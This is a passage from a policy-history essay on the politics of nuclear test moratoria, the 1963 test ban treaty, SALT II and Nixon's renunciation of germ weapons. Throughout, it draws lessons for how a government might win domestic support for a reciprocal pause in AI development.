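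Kennedy accused the Republicans of falling behind in missiles, but he did not extend the charge to the test moratorium. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) quotes a letter he wrote during the campaign to Thomas Murray, a former member of the AEC. He promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests and to negotiate vigorously for a treaty. If the talks failed within a reasonable time, he would resume testing underground. Evidently, not all voters who worried about Soviet missiles demanded more nuclear tests.

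### Pressure on Kennedy in 1961

Kennedy's negotiators brought new compromises to Geneva when the talks resumed in March 1961, and in April they presented the first complete draft treaty the United States had offered. Neither led to progress. The Soviet delegate had opened the March session by demanding that three officials, one of them from the Soviet bloc, jointly run the inspection system. He also complained that France, an American ally, had been testing nuclear weapons since 1960 and might be doing so on America's behalf. Jacobson and Stein consider the accusation false, because the French bombs were too simple to interest American designers, but they think the Soviets might reasonably have worried about a stronger NATO. Because the pause did not cover France, the French tests gave the Soviets a reason to leave it.

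The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted to test again. CIA director Allen Dulles told Kennedy that detecting a small secret Soviet test would be a "matter of luck." At a meeting in May, defense officials and scientists argued that it was too risky for the country to hold back when it did not know what others would do. The public seemed to agree. In a Gallup poll that summer, about twice as many people wanted the United States to resume testing as wanted it to wait.

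This was a large change from 1957. The crisis over West Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights, probably explains much of it. The pause's success may also have weakened public support for it, since fallout had been declining for two years and parents had less to fear.

Kennedy asked a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky whether new tests were urgent. The panel said they were not and judged that the United States would keep some of its lead for a while without them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly criticized the panel's report. In late July Kennedy ordered preparations for tests that would begin no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon," but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

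### The Soviet Union resumes

On August 31, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it set off the first bomb the next day. Burr and Montford write that this solved Kennedy's political problem. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked Stevenson, by then his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times."

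Kennedy wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, so that nobody would think the United States was weak. The AEC could not prepare a large test in time, and the explosion on September 15 yielded only 2.6 kilotons. On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested.

Kennedy took much longer to return to atmospheric tests. Gallup found the public about evenly divided over them in November 1961, just after women in dozens of cities had marched against fallout. He announced his decision to resume them in March 1962 but tried once more to get an agreement before they began on April 25. He still worried about how a photograph of a mushroom cloud over Nevada would look, and asked for the Nevada test to come last. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the nuclear powers carried out a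 record 178 tests in 1962.

The Soviet Union ended the pause by testing first, and it decided to do so before Kennedy had set a date for American tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July that they would resume in the autumn, and that Sakharov objected without success. But the American pause might not have lasted much longer anyway. By August hawks had persuaded Kennedy that he would have to resume testing, and foreign opinion was the main thing holding him back. At most, the episode shows that hawks had not managed to end the pause in almost three years, and that they needed a rival's actions, or at least a crisis, to do so.

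### Who had been fooled

American hawks thought the Soviets had tricked the United States. A test series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while their diplomats were still talking in Geneva. American laboratories had meanwhile let some of their own preparations lapse, as the weak first American test seemed to show. Kennedy accepted much of this argument. When he announced the atmospheric tests, he said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium."

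Supporters of a test ban could point out that the pause had not ended as the hawks predicted. Teller had warned of secret underground tests, but the United States never established that the Soviets had conducted any during the pause, and they resumed testing openly after announcing it. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall nuclear advantage despite the pause, though they thought it could lose that advantage in two or three years if only the Soviets tested in the atmosphere.

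Soviet officials thought the pause had favored the United States. In September 1961, one of them, Igor Usatchev, told an American diplomat that the Soviet Union was reacting to Kennedy's military buildup and to the more advanced American program, and pointed out that the United States had conducted more tests. The pause had kept the Soviet Union in second place, which was one reason Bethe had recommended it. A country behind in AI might likewise see a reciprocal pause as a way to keep it behind.

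For a leader planning an AI pause, the preparations for nuclear tests matter more than the tests themselves. A rival could keep its promise not to train a new model while building data centers and planning its next training run. A leader who had kept laboratories idle would look foolish when the rival resumed training, even if the rival had never cheated.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to Moscow

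In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and for several days the two countries came close to nuclear war before Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The crisis frightened the public and made both leaders more eager for a test ban. It also strengthened Kennedy's reputation for standing up to the Soviets. His approval rating in Gallup polls rose from just over 60 percent to about 75 percent.

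Fear did not quickly lead to a treaty, however. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections on Soviet territory, and the dispute was then over how many to allow.

| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy had authorized a settlement at 5 | 2 or 3 |

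Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. He later admitted that he also kept them out because they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position."

Historians and officials disagree about whether the comprehensive ban failed because of the dispute over verifying an underground ban or because of American politics. *Comprehensive Test Ban* (LBJ Library, 2025), a declassified government history, attributes the failure to the verification dispute. In *Politics over Promise*, Miller (1984) says that Kennedy gave up the comprehensive ban because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to back it and did not think the Senate would approve it without their support.

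Both obstacles were real. In April 1963 the Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments." Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) records their conclusion that a comprehensive ban would endanger national security unless it allowed small tests and provided for on-site inspections. In June, Kennedy's advisers kept their latest draft treaty private because they feared the Chiefs would criticize it before Congress. So Kennedy might well have lost in the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted five inspections. But Khrushchev did not accept five, and by July he had withdrawn his offer to allow any inspections, so Miller's explanation can't be complete.

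A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water did not require inspections, because each country could detect such tests from outside the other's borders. In May 1963, 34 senators sponsored a resolution in favor of such a ban, including Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat and fierce anti-communist who had criticized the administration's earlier proposals. On June 10, in a speech at American University, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He had ruled out another uninspected moratorium the year before, but compliance with this one could be checked without inspectors.

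Khrushchev, who wanted to isolate China, accepted the limited ban in July. The negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. A large AI training run would be more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, because it takes place inside a building and identifying it may require an on-site inspection.

### What the Joint Chiefs wanted

Kennedy needed 67 votes to ratify the test ban treaty if every senator voted, and he thought the Joint Chiefs could decide the outcome. He had already made one of his own advisers, General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, but even Taylor questioned the limited ban in July, before Kennedy cut him off by saying it was "to the advantage of the U.S." Kreps and colleagues observe that presidents can often appoint sympathetic chiefs, and that the chiefs' support is necessary for an arms treaty but not always enough.

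The Chiefs endorsed the treaty in August. Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* says that they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions on a test ban. They thought the treaty had some military disadvantages and worried that "euphoria" might make the West less vigilant. But they judged that it would divide the Soviet Union from China and help to stabilize world politics, provided that the government adopted four safeguards:

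- an aggressive program of underground tests;
- strong weapons laboratories that would keep improving the technology;
- facilities that could quickly resume atmospheric tests;
- better equipment for detecting other countries' tests.

Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy aide, called this a "high price." The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. It paid for ships, aircraft, laboratories and a permanent staff, so that the country would not be caught unprepared again, as it had been in 1961. The safeguards were side payments in the sense already described, though the Chiefs had a military reason for each.

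The safeguards also won over Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat and one of the Senate's leading authorities on nuclear weapons. He was much more hawkish than most of his party and had been skeptical of the test ban talks. He pressed the administration to explain how it would carry out the safeguards, and he voted for the treaty after it did. On September 10 Kennedy put his assurances in a letter to the Senate leaders of both parties. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, read it aloud and came out for the treaty. The letter let hawks who backed the treaty defend their votes as support for a strong testing program.

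The treaty also allowed a country to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject threatened its supreme interests. An exit clause weakened the commitment, but the White House considered one essential for Senate support, partly because China was about to test its first bomb.

### Teller's testimony and the replies

Teller testified to senators in August that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be a far greater one. His main argument had shifted from secret underground tests, which the treaty allowed, to missile defense. The Soviets had tested large weapons high in the atmosphere in 1961 and 1962, and he thought they might have learned how to destroy incoming missiles. He argued that the United States would need atmospheric tests to catch up and to learn whether its missiles and radar could survive such explosions.

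Harold Brown, who directed research at the Pentagon and had once run Livermore, answered that the difficult parts of missile defense were the radar, the interceptor missile and the problem of telling warheads from decoys. Engineers could work on all of these without atmospheric tests, and they could develop warheads through underground tests. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also supported the treaty. Livermore's director, John Foster, shared many of Teller's technical objections, so senators could not settle the question by counting the scientists on each side.

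McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would help preserve America's nuclear lead. According to the retelling of his testimony in Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today* (1963), he said that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" to Soviet ones and that the country had tens of thousands of warheads. All but one of the witnesses before the Foreign Relations Committee believed that the United States was ahead, according to the Senate debate in CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty -Understandings* (1963).

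Officials could make McNamara's case for an AI pause only while their country was clearly leading and they could prove it. That case also explains why the charge of weakness did less harm in 1963 than talk of a missile gap had in 1960. The government was now willing to describe its arsenal in public, and its generals were vouching for the treaty, though General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, did so without enthusiasm. He told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the United States had not already signed it.

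### How the public moved

Kennedy doubted that the public would support the treaty without persuasion. On July 26 he told television viewers that a limited ban was "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race," as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. By the White House's count, letters to Congress in early August ran about 15 to 1 against the treaty. Kennedy met Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace campaigner, and other supporters to plan a campaign. Their citizens' committee bought advertisements and recruited business leaders, scientists, clergy and union officials to write and speak in favor of the treaty.

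Louis Harris polls found that unqualified approval of the test ban treaty rose from about half of Americans in July to about 80 percent in September. The mail to Congress also became much more favorable. The early letters had been a poor guide to public opinion because the treaty's opponents felt more strongly and were more likely to write. Kennedy had learned this in June, when his American University speech brought the White House fewer than 1,000 letters and a bill on freight rates brought more than 28,000.

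Other factors besides the advertising contributed to the change. Between July and September the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty, prominent Republicans came out for it, and the public learned its terms. Years of antinuclear campaigning had also prepared people to want an end to fallout. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Eight Republicans and 11 Democrats voted no. Most of the Democrats were southerners, including Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee.

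### What stopped and what continued

After signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never again tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and kept testing there for years, but fallout still dropped sharply. The drop was a major success for public health. It also reduced the harm that had led people to protest, and the movement against testing soon lost much of its strength.

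After the treaty, the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests, all underground, before it stopped in 1992. National Security Archive (2013) describes radioactive gas from American and Soviet underground tests crossing international borders after 1963. Underground tests were more expensive and ruled out some experiments, such as trials of very large bombs. But Miller judges that the treaty did not especially constrain the superpowers' weapons programs. Burr and Montford go further, saying it made weapons development easier by making underground testing routine.

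The 1963 test ban treaty is good evidence that a president can persuade Congress to accept a halt to the visible part of a dangerous activity, but much weaker evidence about stopping the activity itself, which an AGI pause would require. An equivalent bargain on AI might ban the public release of dangerous models while funding a larger program to train them in secret.

### Votes lost and prices paid

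There is little sign that voters punished anyone for either the moratorium or the treaty. Eisenhower's party lost 48 House seats in November 1958, days after the pause began, but the country was coming out of a recession and Americans were still upset about Sputnik. More people approved than disapproved of Eisenhower's performance throughout the pause. Kennedy's approval rating stayed above 70 percent in the months after the Soviets resumed testing, perhaps because people rallied to him and he resumed testing too. Nobody can know how voters would have reacted if he had refused to test while the Soviets continued.

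Kennedy thought the electoral risk was serious and told aides that he would gladly give up reelection for the treaty if he had to. The day after the Senate vote, he mentioned the treaty in Billings, Montana, expecting little interest, and the crowd cheered. He was killed that November, before voters could judge him on it. Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona, who had voted against the treaty, became the Republican candidate for president in 1964. One of Lyndon Johnson's advertisements showed a little girl eating ice cream while a narrator talked about strontium-90 and reminded viewers of Goldwater's vote. Johnson won 61 percent of the vote. He would probably have won easily without the issue, but his campaign clearly thought that opposing the test ban was unpopular.

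The larger political costs came from bargaining with officials and senators. The Joint Chiefs got the four safeguards, and their resistance helped keep a comprehensive ban out of reach. These costs were partly electoral, though indirectly, because Kennedy feared how senators and the public would react if the Chiefs testified against him. But he settled with the Chiefs privately, before most voters had formed an opinion, and the settlement left the laboratories free to keep improving the weapons.

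## The campaign against the SALT II treaty, 1976 to 1980

Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs and enough hawkish senators by promising to keep testing underground. Sixteen years later, President Jimmy Carter raised defense spending to try to win approval for SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, but the Senate never voted on it. The treaty's failure counts against the idea that a dove can get restraint approved by conceding enough.

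### Nixon's agreements and Carter's treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 and produced two agreements in 1972, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each country defend only two sites against missiles. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from adding missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. It allowed the United States 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union 1,608 and 740, according to Oyos's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). The United States was ahead in bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and in MIRVs, which are warheads carried on the same missile but aimed at different targets.

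Nixon's aides expected as many as 20 senators to oppose him, but the Senate approved each agreement by 88–2. Kreps and colleagues describe how he courted hawks before he left for the Moscow summit. One aide, Alexander Haig, predicted trouble from the Republican right but thought they had "nowhere else to go." Henry Jackson, the Democratic senator whose support had helped pass the 1963 test ban, wanted equal limits for both countries. Nixon put off part of the conflict by backing Jackson's amendment, which called for equality in the next treaty. His successors had to negotiate that treaty.

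Gerald Ford nearly finished the SALT II treaty. But in 1976 Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, and even a Republican president could fear looking weak in a primary. Ford put the talks on hold and stopped using the word "détente," the name for relaxed relations with Moscow. Miller reports that Ford came to regret the delay.

Carter lost more time in March 1977, when he proposed much deeper cuts and announced them publicly before the Soviets had seen them. Moscow rejected the proposal. His recognition of Communist China in December 1978 led the Soviets to delay the signing summit by three or four months. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with a lower limit of 1,320 on missiles with MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation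 Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### How the opposition organized

Opponents of SALT II were active before Carter took office. In 1975 a board of presidential advisers, worried that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, wanted outsiders to write a rival assessment. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, when Ford needed to placate the right wing of his party. Three groups of outsiders, known as Team B, studied Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic goals.

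The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led Team B's group on Soviet goals, which concluded that Moscow wanted nuclear superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The findings leaked to the press soon after Carter's election. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, credits Team B with exposing bad habits among analysts, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Cahn's *Killing Detente* blames the exercise for helping to derail détente. By the time Carter took office, newspapers had reported on a government-sponsored study that contradicted the intelligence behind his policy.

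Several members of Team B also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group formed that November to warn about Soviet power and call for more defense spending. Its leading expert on nuclear weapons was Paul Nitze, a Democrat who had helped negotiate SALT I and hoped for a job under Carter. In July 1976 he went to Carter's mother's house in Plains, Georgia, to advise the candidate, and argued with most of the other advisers about Soviet strength. Harold Brown, who became Carter's defense secretary, later recalled suggesting Nitze for a senior Pentagon post. Carter rejected the suggestion because of that meeting, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

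Nitze kept his security clearances and became the treaty's best-informed critic. Carter met him and other committee members in August 1977 and in his diary called it "an unpleasant meeting." A job for Nitze would have been a much smaller concession than those Carter later made, but it might not have prevented his opposition. To please Jackson, the administration let his protégé, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs in the negotiations. Rowny resigned just before the Vienna summit and then testified against the treaty.

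Jackson compared SALT II to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid war. People could understand the comparison without knowing anything about launchers or warheads. Carter reportedly refused to use an umbrella when he landed in the rain in Vienna because Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister at Munich, was famous for carrying one.

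In March 1979 the committee published a poll in which 71 percent of people with an opinion on SALT II either opposed it or wanted more protection for American interests before supporting it. Combining the two groups made the treaty look less popular than it may have been. But Miller thinks the treaty's opponents made their case more effectively than the administration. He also notes that Americans supported arms control in the abstract but were often lukewarm about particular agreements.

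### The window of vulnerability

Nitze's strategic argument began with the number of warheads each missile carried. If every missile carries one warhead, a country attacking silos uses up more missiles than it destroys, because some warheads miss. With MIRVs, which put several separately targeted warheads on one missile, the attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large SS-18 missiles with up to 10 warheads each, or about 3,000 warheads. Firing two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would take only 2,108. Nitze expected that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy 90 percent of America's land-based missiles with a third of their own MIRVed missiles.

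The president would still have submarines and bombers. But most submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so the obvious targets would be Soviet cities. The Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. Nitze thought a president might surrender rather than retaliate. He worried less about an attack than about Soviet leaders believing that one would succeed. They might take more risks in places such as the Middle East, confident that the Americans would back down as Khrushchev had over Cuba.

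Hawks called this period of danger the "window of vulnerability" and expected it to last until the United States had a better-protected force, which they hoped to build around the MX missile. Nitze argued that SALT II would worsen the problem. The treaty did little to reduce the total weight that Soviet missiles could carry, and it would expire at the end of 1985, when he expected the balance to be least favorable to the United States. He also thought it would reassure Congress so much that it would refuse to fund new weapons.

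Some of Nitze's critics accepted part of his argument. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, told the White House that the danger to American silos was "unpleasantly real" but that Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible." Brown thought casualty estimates were far too uncertain to guide decisions. Nitze himself calculated in 1979 that the United States would still have about 65 percent of its submarine missiles and half of its bombers after a Soviet attack. A Soviet leader would have had to risk his whole country on the assumption that an American president would not use them.

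Later evidence weakened the hawks' argument. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) used Soviet archival documents and found that American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which could not have carried out a successful first strike. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* adds that Soviet military production was beginning to stagnate when Team B issued its warning. In 1983 a commission appointed by Reagan recommended putting MX missiles in the existing silos that hawks had called vulnerable, partly because bombers and submarines would help deter an attack on them.

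The hawks were right that SALT II would allow a large Soviet buildup. According to a Reagan-era letter in The American Presidency Project's collection, the Soviet Union had about 5,000 ballistic missile warheads when the two countries signed the treaty and more than 9,000 several years later. The Soviet Union also intervened in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, although its missiles may have had little to do with those decisions.

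Senators in 1979 couldn't consult the Soviet archives that would have answered the charge. The evidence had also been unavailable during the missile gap debate in 1960, but this time the people making the charge had read secret estimates. During an AI pause, someone who had recently left an AI laboratory or an intelligence agency could speak with similar authority about a rival's progress.

### The bomber Carter canceled

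On June 30, 1977, Carter canceled the B-1, a supersonic bomber meant to replace the aging B-52. He had promised during the campaign to cut $5 billion to $7 billion from the military budget and wanted the money for domestic programs. He also had a good military reason, since B-52s could launch cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft carrying warheads, from a safe distance and at lower cost. The government was also developing a stealth bomber, but Carter couldn't mention it in his defense because the program was secret.

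Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the decision to give up the bomber "politically costly" because critics treated it as proof that the president was soft on defense and was disarming unilaterally. The critics had a point about bargaining, since Moscow had rejected Carter's arms proposals three months earlier and he got nothing in return for the bomber. But many of them might have called the same decision thrifty if a hawk had made it.

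Nixon had promised to fund the B-1 bomber as part of the package that won the Joint Chiefs' support for SALT I. Carter canceled the bomber in 1977, and Reagan revived it in 1981. The cancellation gave hawks a reason to want more than promises, because anyone who supports restraint in return for a weapons program has to trust later presidents and Congresses to continue the program.

### What Nunn wanted

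Two days after the midterm elections of November 1978, Madeleine Albright, then on Carter's National Security Council staff, counted the Senate votes for SALT II. By her count, the administration had to keep every senator who already supported the treaty and win over 20 of the 24 who were undecided. The Joint Chiefs agreed fairly easily to support the treaty in return for concessions on defense programs, but Jackson did not. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader, wanted to run for president, and Carter's aides hoped he would support the treaty in exchange for a large and well-publicized concession. He announced his opposition on June 27, 1979.

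Carter sought the endorsement of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and defense specialist whom conservatives trusted. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, explained that senators looked for a colleague they could trust on the treaty. "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head," he told a reporter.

Nunn had doubts about verification, but his main complaint was that Carter had neglected the military. In July he offered to support the treaty in return for substantial increases in the defense budget. Carter had asked for growth of 3 percent a year after inflation. On August 2 Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. With a starting budget of roughly $130 billion a year, 4 percent growth would cost about $21 billion more over five years than 3 percent growth, and 5 percent growth would cost about $43 billion more.

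Carter resisted. He wanted arms control partly to free money for domestic programs, and Nunn was asking for more than the Pentagon had requested. Offering too much could also lose the votes of senators who opposed an arms buildup. In March three senators, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, had urged Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by adding weapons that the treaty didn't cover. With inflation above 10 percent, Carter's advisers also feared appearing to buy the treaty's approval.

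Even so, Carter conceded part of the increase in October, and on December 12 he announced growth of about 4 percent. One conservative opponent had already told the *Washington Post*, "I smell ratification." On December 17, however, Carter replied to a letter of concern from Nunn and 18 other senators. The group included eight Democrats and was more than half as large as the minority needed to defeat the treaty. In that reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter proposed early meetings and said he was "confident we can find the common ground."

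Kreps and colleagues assume in their model that a treaty and its side payment take effect together or not at all. Carter's offer wasn't tied to the treaty in this way. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the administration's argument in the spring of 1979 that its planned spending increases would be necessary even without SALT. Hawks could therefore accept the increases and still vote against the treaty. A president negotiating over an AI pause could avoid some of this problem by putting the pause and the concessions in one bill.

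### Cuba, Iran and Afghanistan

In late August 1979, Senator Frank Church of Idaho publicized the presence of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The brigade was left over from the missile crisis, but many people took it for a new threat. Church chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and supported SALT II, but he was facing a difficult reelection campaign, and he said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade remained. The dispute delayed the hearings and made senators doubt that American intelligence would catch Soviet cheating.

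The revolution in Iran in early 1979 had already raised that doubt, because the CIA lost bases there from which it had monitored Soviet missile tests. Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, told Carter that this loss especially worried him, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. On November 4 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty that month, 9–6. In December the Armed Services Committee voted 10–0, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report by Jackson that was hostile to the treaty.

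The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that Democratic leaders had urged Carter to seek the delay before Republicans could claim to have forced a withdrawal. The treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar, but Carter had in effect withdrawn it. Baker claimed victory, and Reagan said the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid defeat.

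### Whether the treaty was already lost

The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues quote, concluded the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in "middle to late August," before the brigade became news. Others doubt that it ever had enough support. Mohr reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, which opposed the treaty, says the treaty lacked the votes before the invasion of Afghanistan. Oyos calls the outcome too close to predict.

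Caldwell may be right about the votes, but an August vote was never likely. The hearings had begun only in July, and senators were away for most of August. Carter had also just resisted Nunn's terms in public, so he lacked a hawk's endorsement. He eventually planned for a floor debate early in 1980 and a vote in early spring, as Southerland reported in *Delay on SALT* (1980). Carter might have done better to finish Ford's nearly complete treaty in 1977. The Senate could then have voted before any of the three crises, but he would have had to defend the treaty soon after canceling the B-1.

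The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan convinced many senators that the Soviet Union could not be trusted, and by January 1980 no increase in the defense budget could have bought an endorsement that would reassure them. But invading a neighbor is different from cheating on a treaty, and satellites could largely check whether the Soviets were complying with this one. A reciprocal AI pause could collapse in the same way. If China blockaded Taiwan, Congress might turn against the pause even if Chinese laboratories were obeying it.

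### What SALT II cost Carter in 1980

Reagan beat Carter in November 1980 by about 51 percent to 41, and Carter won only six states. SALT II was at most a minor cause. Consumer prices rose about 13.5 percent that year, and unemployment passed 7 percent. Iran held hostages from the American embassy throughout the campaign, and eight American servicemen died in a failed rescue attempt in April. Carter's approval rating had fallen below 40 percent in 1978, before he signed the treaty. It rose sharply in the weeks after the embassy seizure, while the treaty was still before the Senate.

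Carter evidently thought that arms control would help him against Reagan, who called SALT II "fatally flawed." According to *Letter to Ronald Reagan*, by the hawkish Republicans James McClure, Malcolm Wallop and Steve Symms, Carter described the election as a "national referendum" on the treaty. Symms narrowly beat Frank Church in Idaho in the same election, so Church's demand about the Soviet brigade in Cuba did not save his seat.

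The broader charge of weakness probably did hurt Carter. In the 1980 General Social Survey, more than half of Americans said the country spent too little on defense, about twice the share in 1978. Reagan accused him of leaning toward unilateral disarmament. SALT II contributed to his reputation for weakness, but so did his cancellation of the B-1 bomber, the treaties giving up the Panama Canal, the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and nobody can separate their effects. An AI pause might likewise do the most damage to a president whom many voters already thought weak.

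The treaty did its clearest political damage to the rest of Carter's agenda. He took office hoping to cut military spending and spend the savings on domestic programs. He ended up seeking five years of real increases in military spending and developing the MX missile, without getting the treaty ratified.

### Limits without a Senate vote

Both countries largely observed SALT II anyway. Carter and Brezhnev each said they would comply if the other side did, and Reagan continued the policy after he took office. In 1985 he had the Navy dismantle a missile submarine to stay within the limits, although he accused Moscow of violations. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says both nations honored the agreement until it expired in 1985.

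The United States first exceeded the limits in November 1986, when the Air Force equipped one more B-52 with cruise missiles. By then the two countries had shown substantial restraint for more than seven years without ratification, mostly under Reagan, a hawk who had campaigned against the treaty. The limits were loose enough for the Soviet Union to add thousands of warheads, so keeping to them was much easier than keeping to a halt in AI training would be. Support for the limits had also grown. The Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II* reported that 47 Democrats and 10 Republicans signed a letter asking him to return to them. That was a majority of the Senate, but ten short of the two thirds Carter had needed for ratification.

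## Halts that cost their authors little

The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, a supersonic airliner in 1971 and nuclear tests in 1992. Other countries were free to continue each time, yet the politicians responsible suffered almost no political damage at home. Historians know a great deal about SALT II because the fight over it produced hearings, leaks and memoirs. A halt that few people resist leaves a much thinner record, so anyone who studied only the famous fights would probably overestimate how dangerous restraint is for a politician.

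### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The Army had been developing these weapons since 1943 at what became Fort Detrick in Maryland, and it produced them in bulk at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

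The Joint Chiefs preferred to keep the option of making germ weapons, but they didn't resist strongly. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and the wind can carry them back to the army that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire.

Secret American field trials had shown, though, that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes these trials and says it is plausible that officials gave the weapons up partly because they were so cheap that a poor country might use them as a substitute for an atomic bomb. By renouncing them, Nixon could suggest, misleadingly, that they weren't worth having. If that was part of the motive, the renunciation protected an American advantage, as Bethe's group had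 expected a nuclear test pause to do in 1958.

The Vietnam War gave Nixon another reason to give up biological weapons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking his government for using herbicides such as Agent Orange, and ten days before the announcement several hundred thousand people had marched against the war in Washington. Giving up biological weapons made him look peaceable without taking anything away from the troops, because he kept the herbicides and tear gas they were using in Vietnam. He also kept a stock of chemical weapons for retaliation.

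Scientists and workers at Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff had the most to lose from Nixon's halt to the biological weapons program. Some lost their jobs, but in 1971 Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research, and the germ plant at Pine Bluff became a center for studying toxic substances. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons internationally, opened for signature in 1972, and the Senate approved it 90–0 in December 1974. Nixon's hawkish reputation may have spared him some suspicion, but few senators would have fought hard for these weapons under any president.

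The Soviet Union signed the convention and then cheated. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that concealed much of a weapons program employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised their suspicions in 1980 but couldn't prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992, when Nixon had been out of office for almost 18 years. In *Biohazard* (1999) Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans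 were lying too.

Hawks who distrusted Moscow were right, but Nixon suffered no political damage because voters couldn't see what the Soviets were doing. Such secrecy makes a halt less risky for the leader but more dangerous for the country. In this case, American nuclear weapons limited the danger. If China hid an AGI project during a pause, the president would also escape criticism for a while, but it is much less clear what would protect the country once the project succeeded.

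### The airliner Congress stopped paying for

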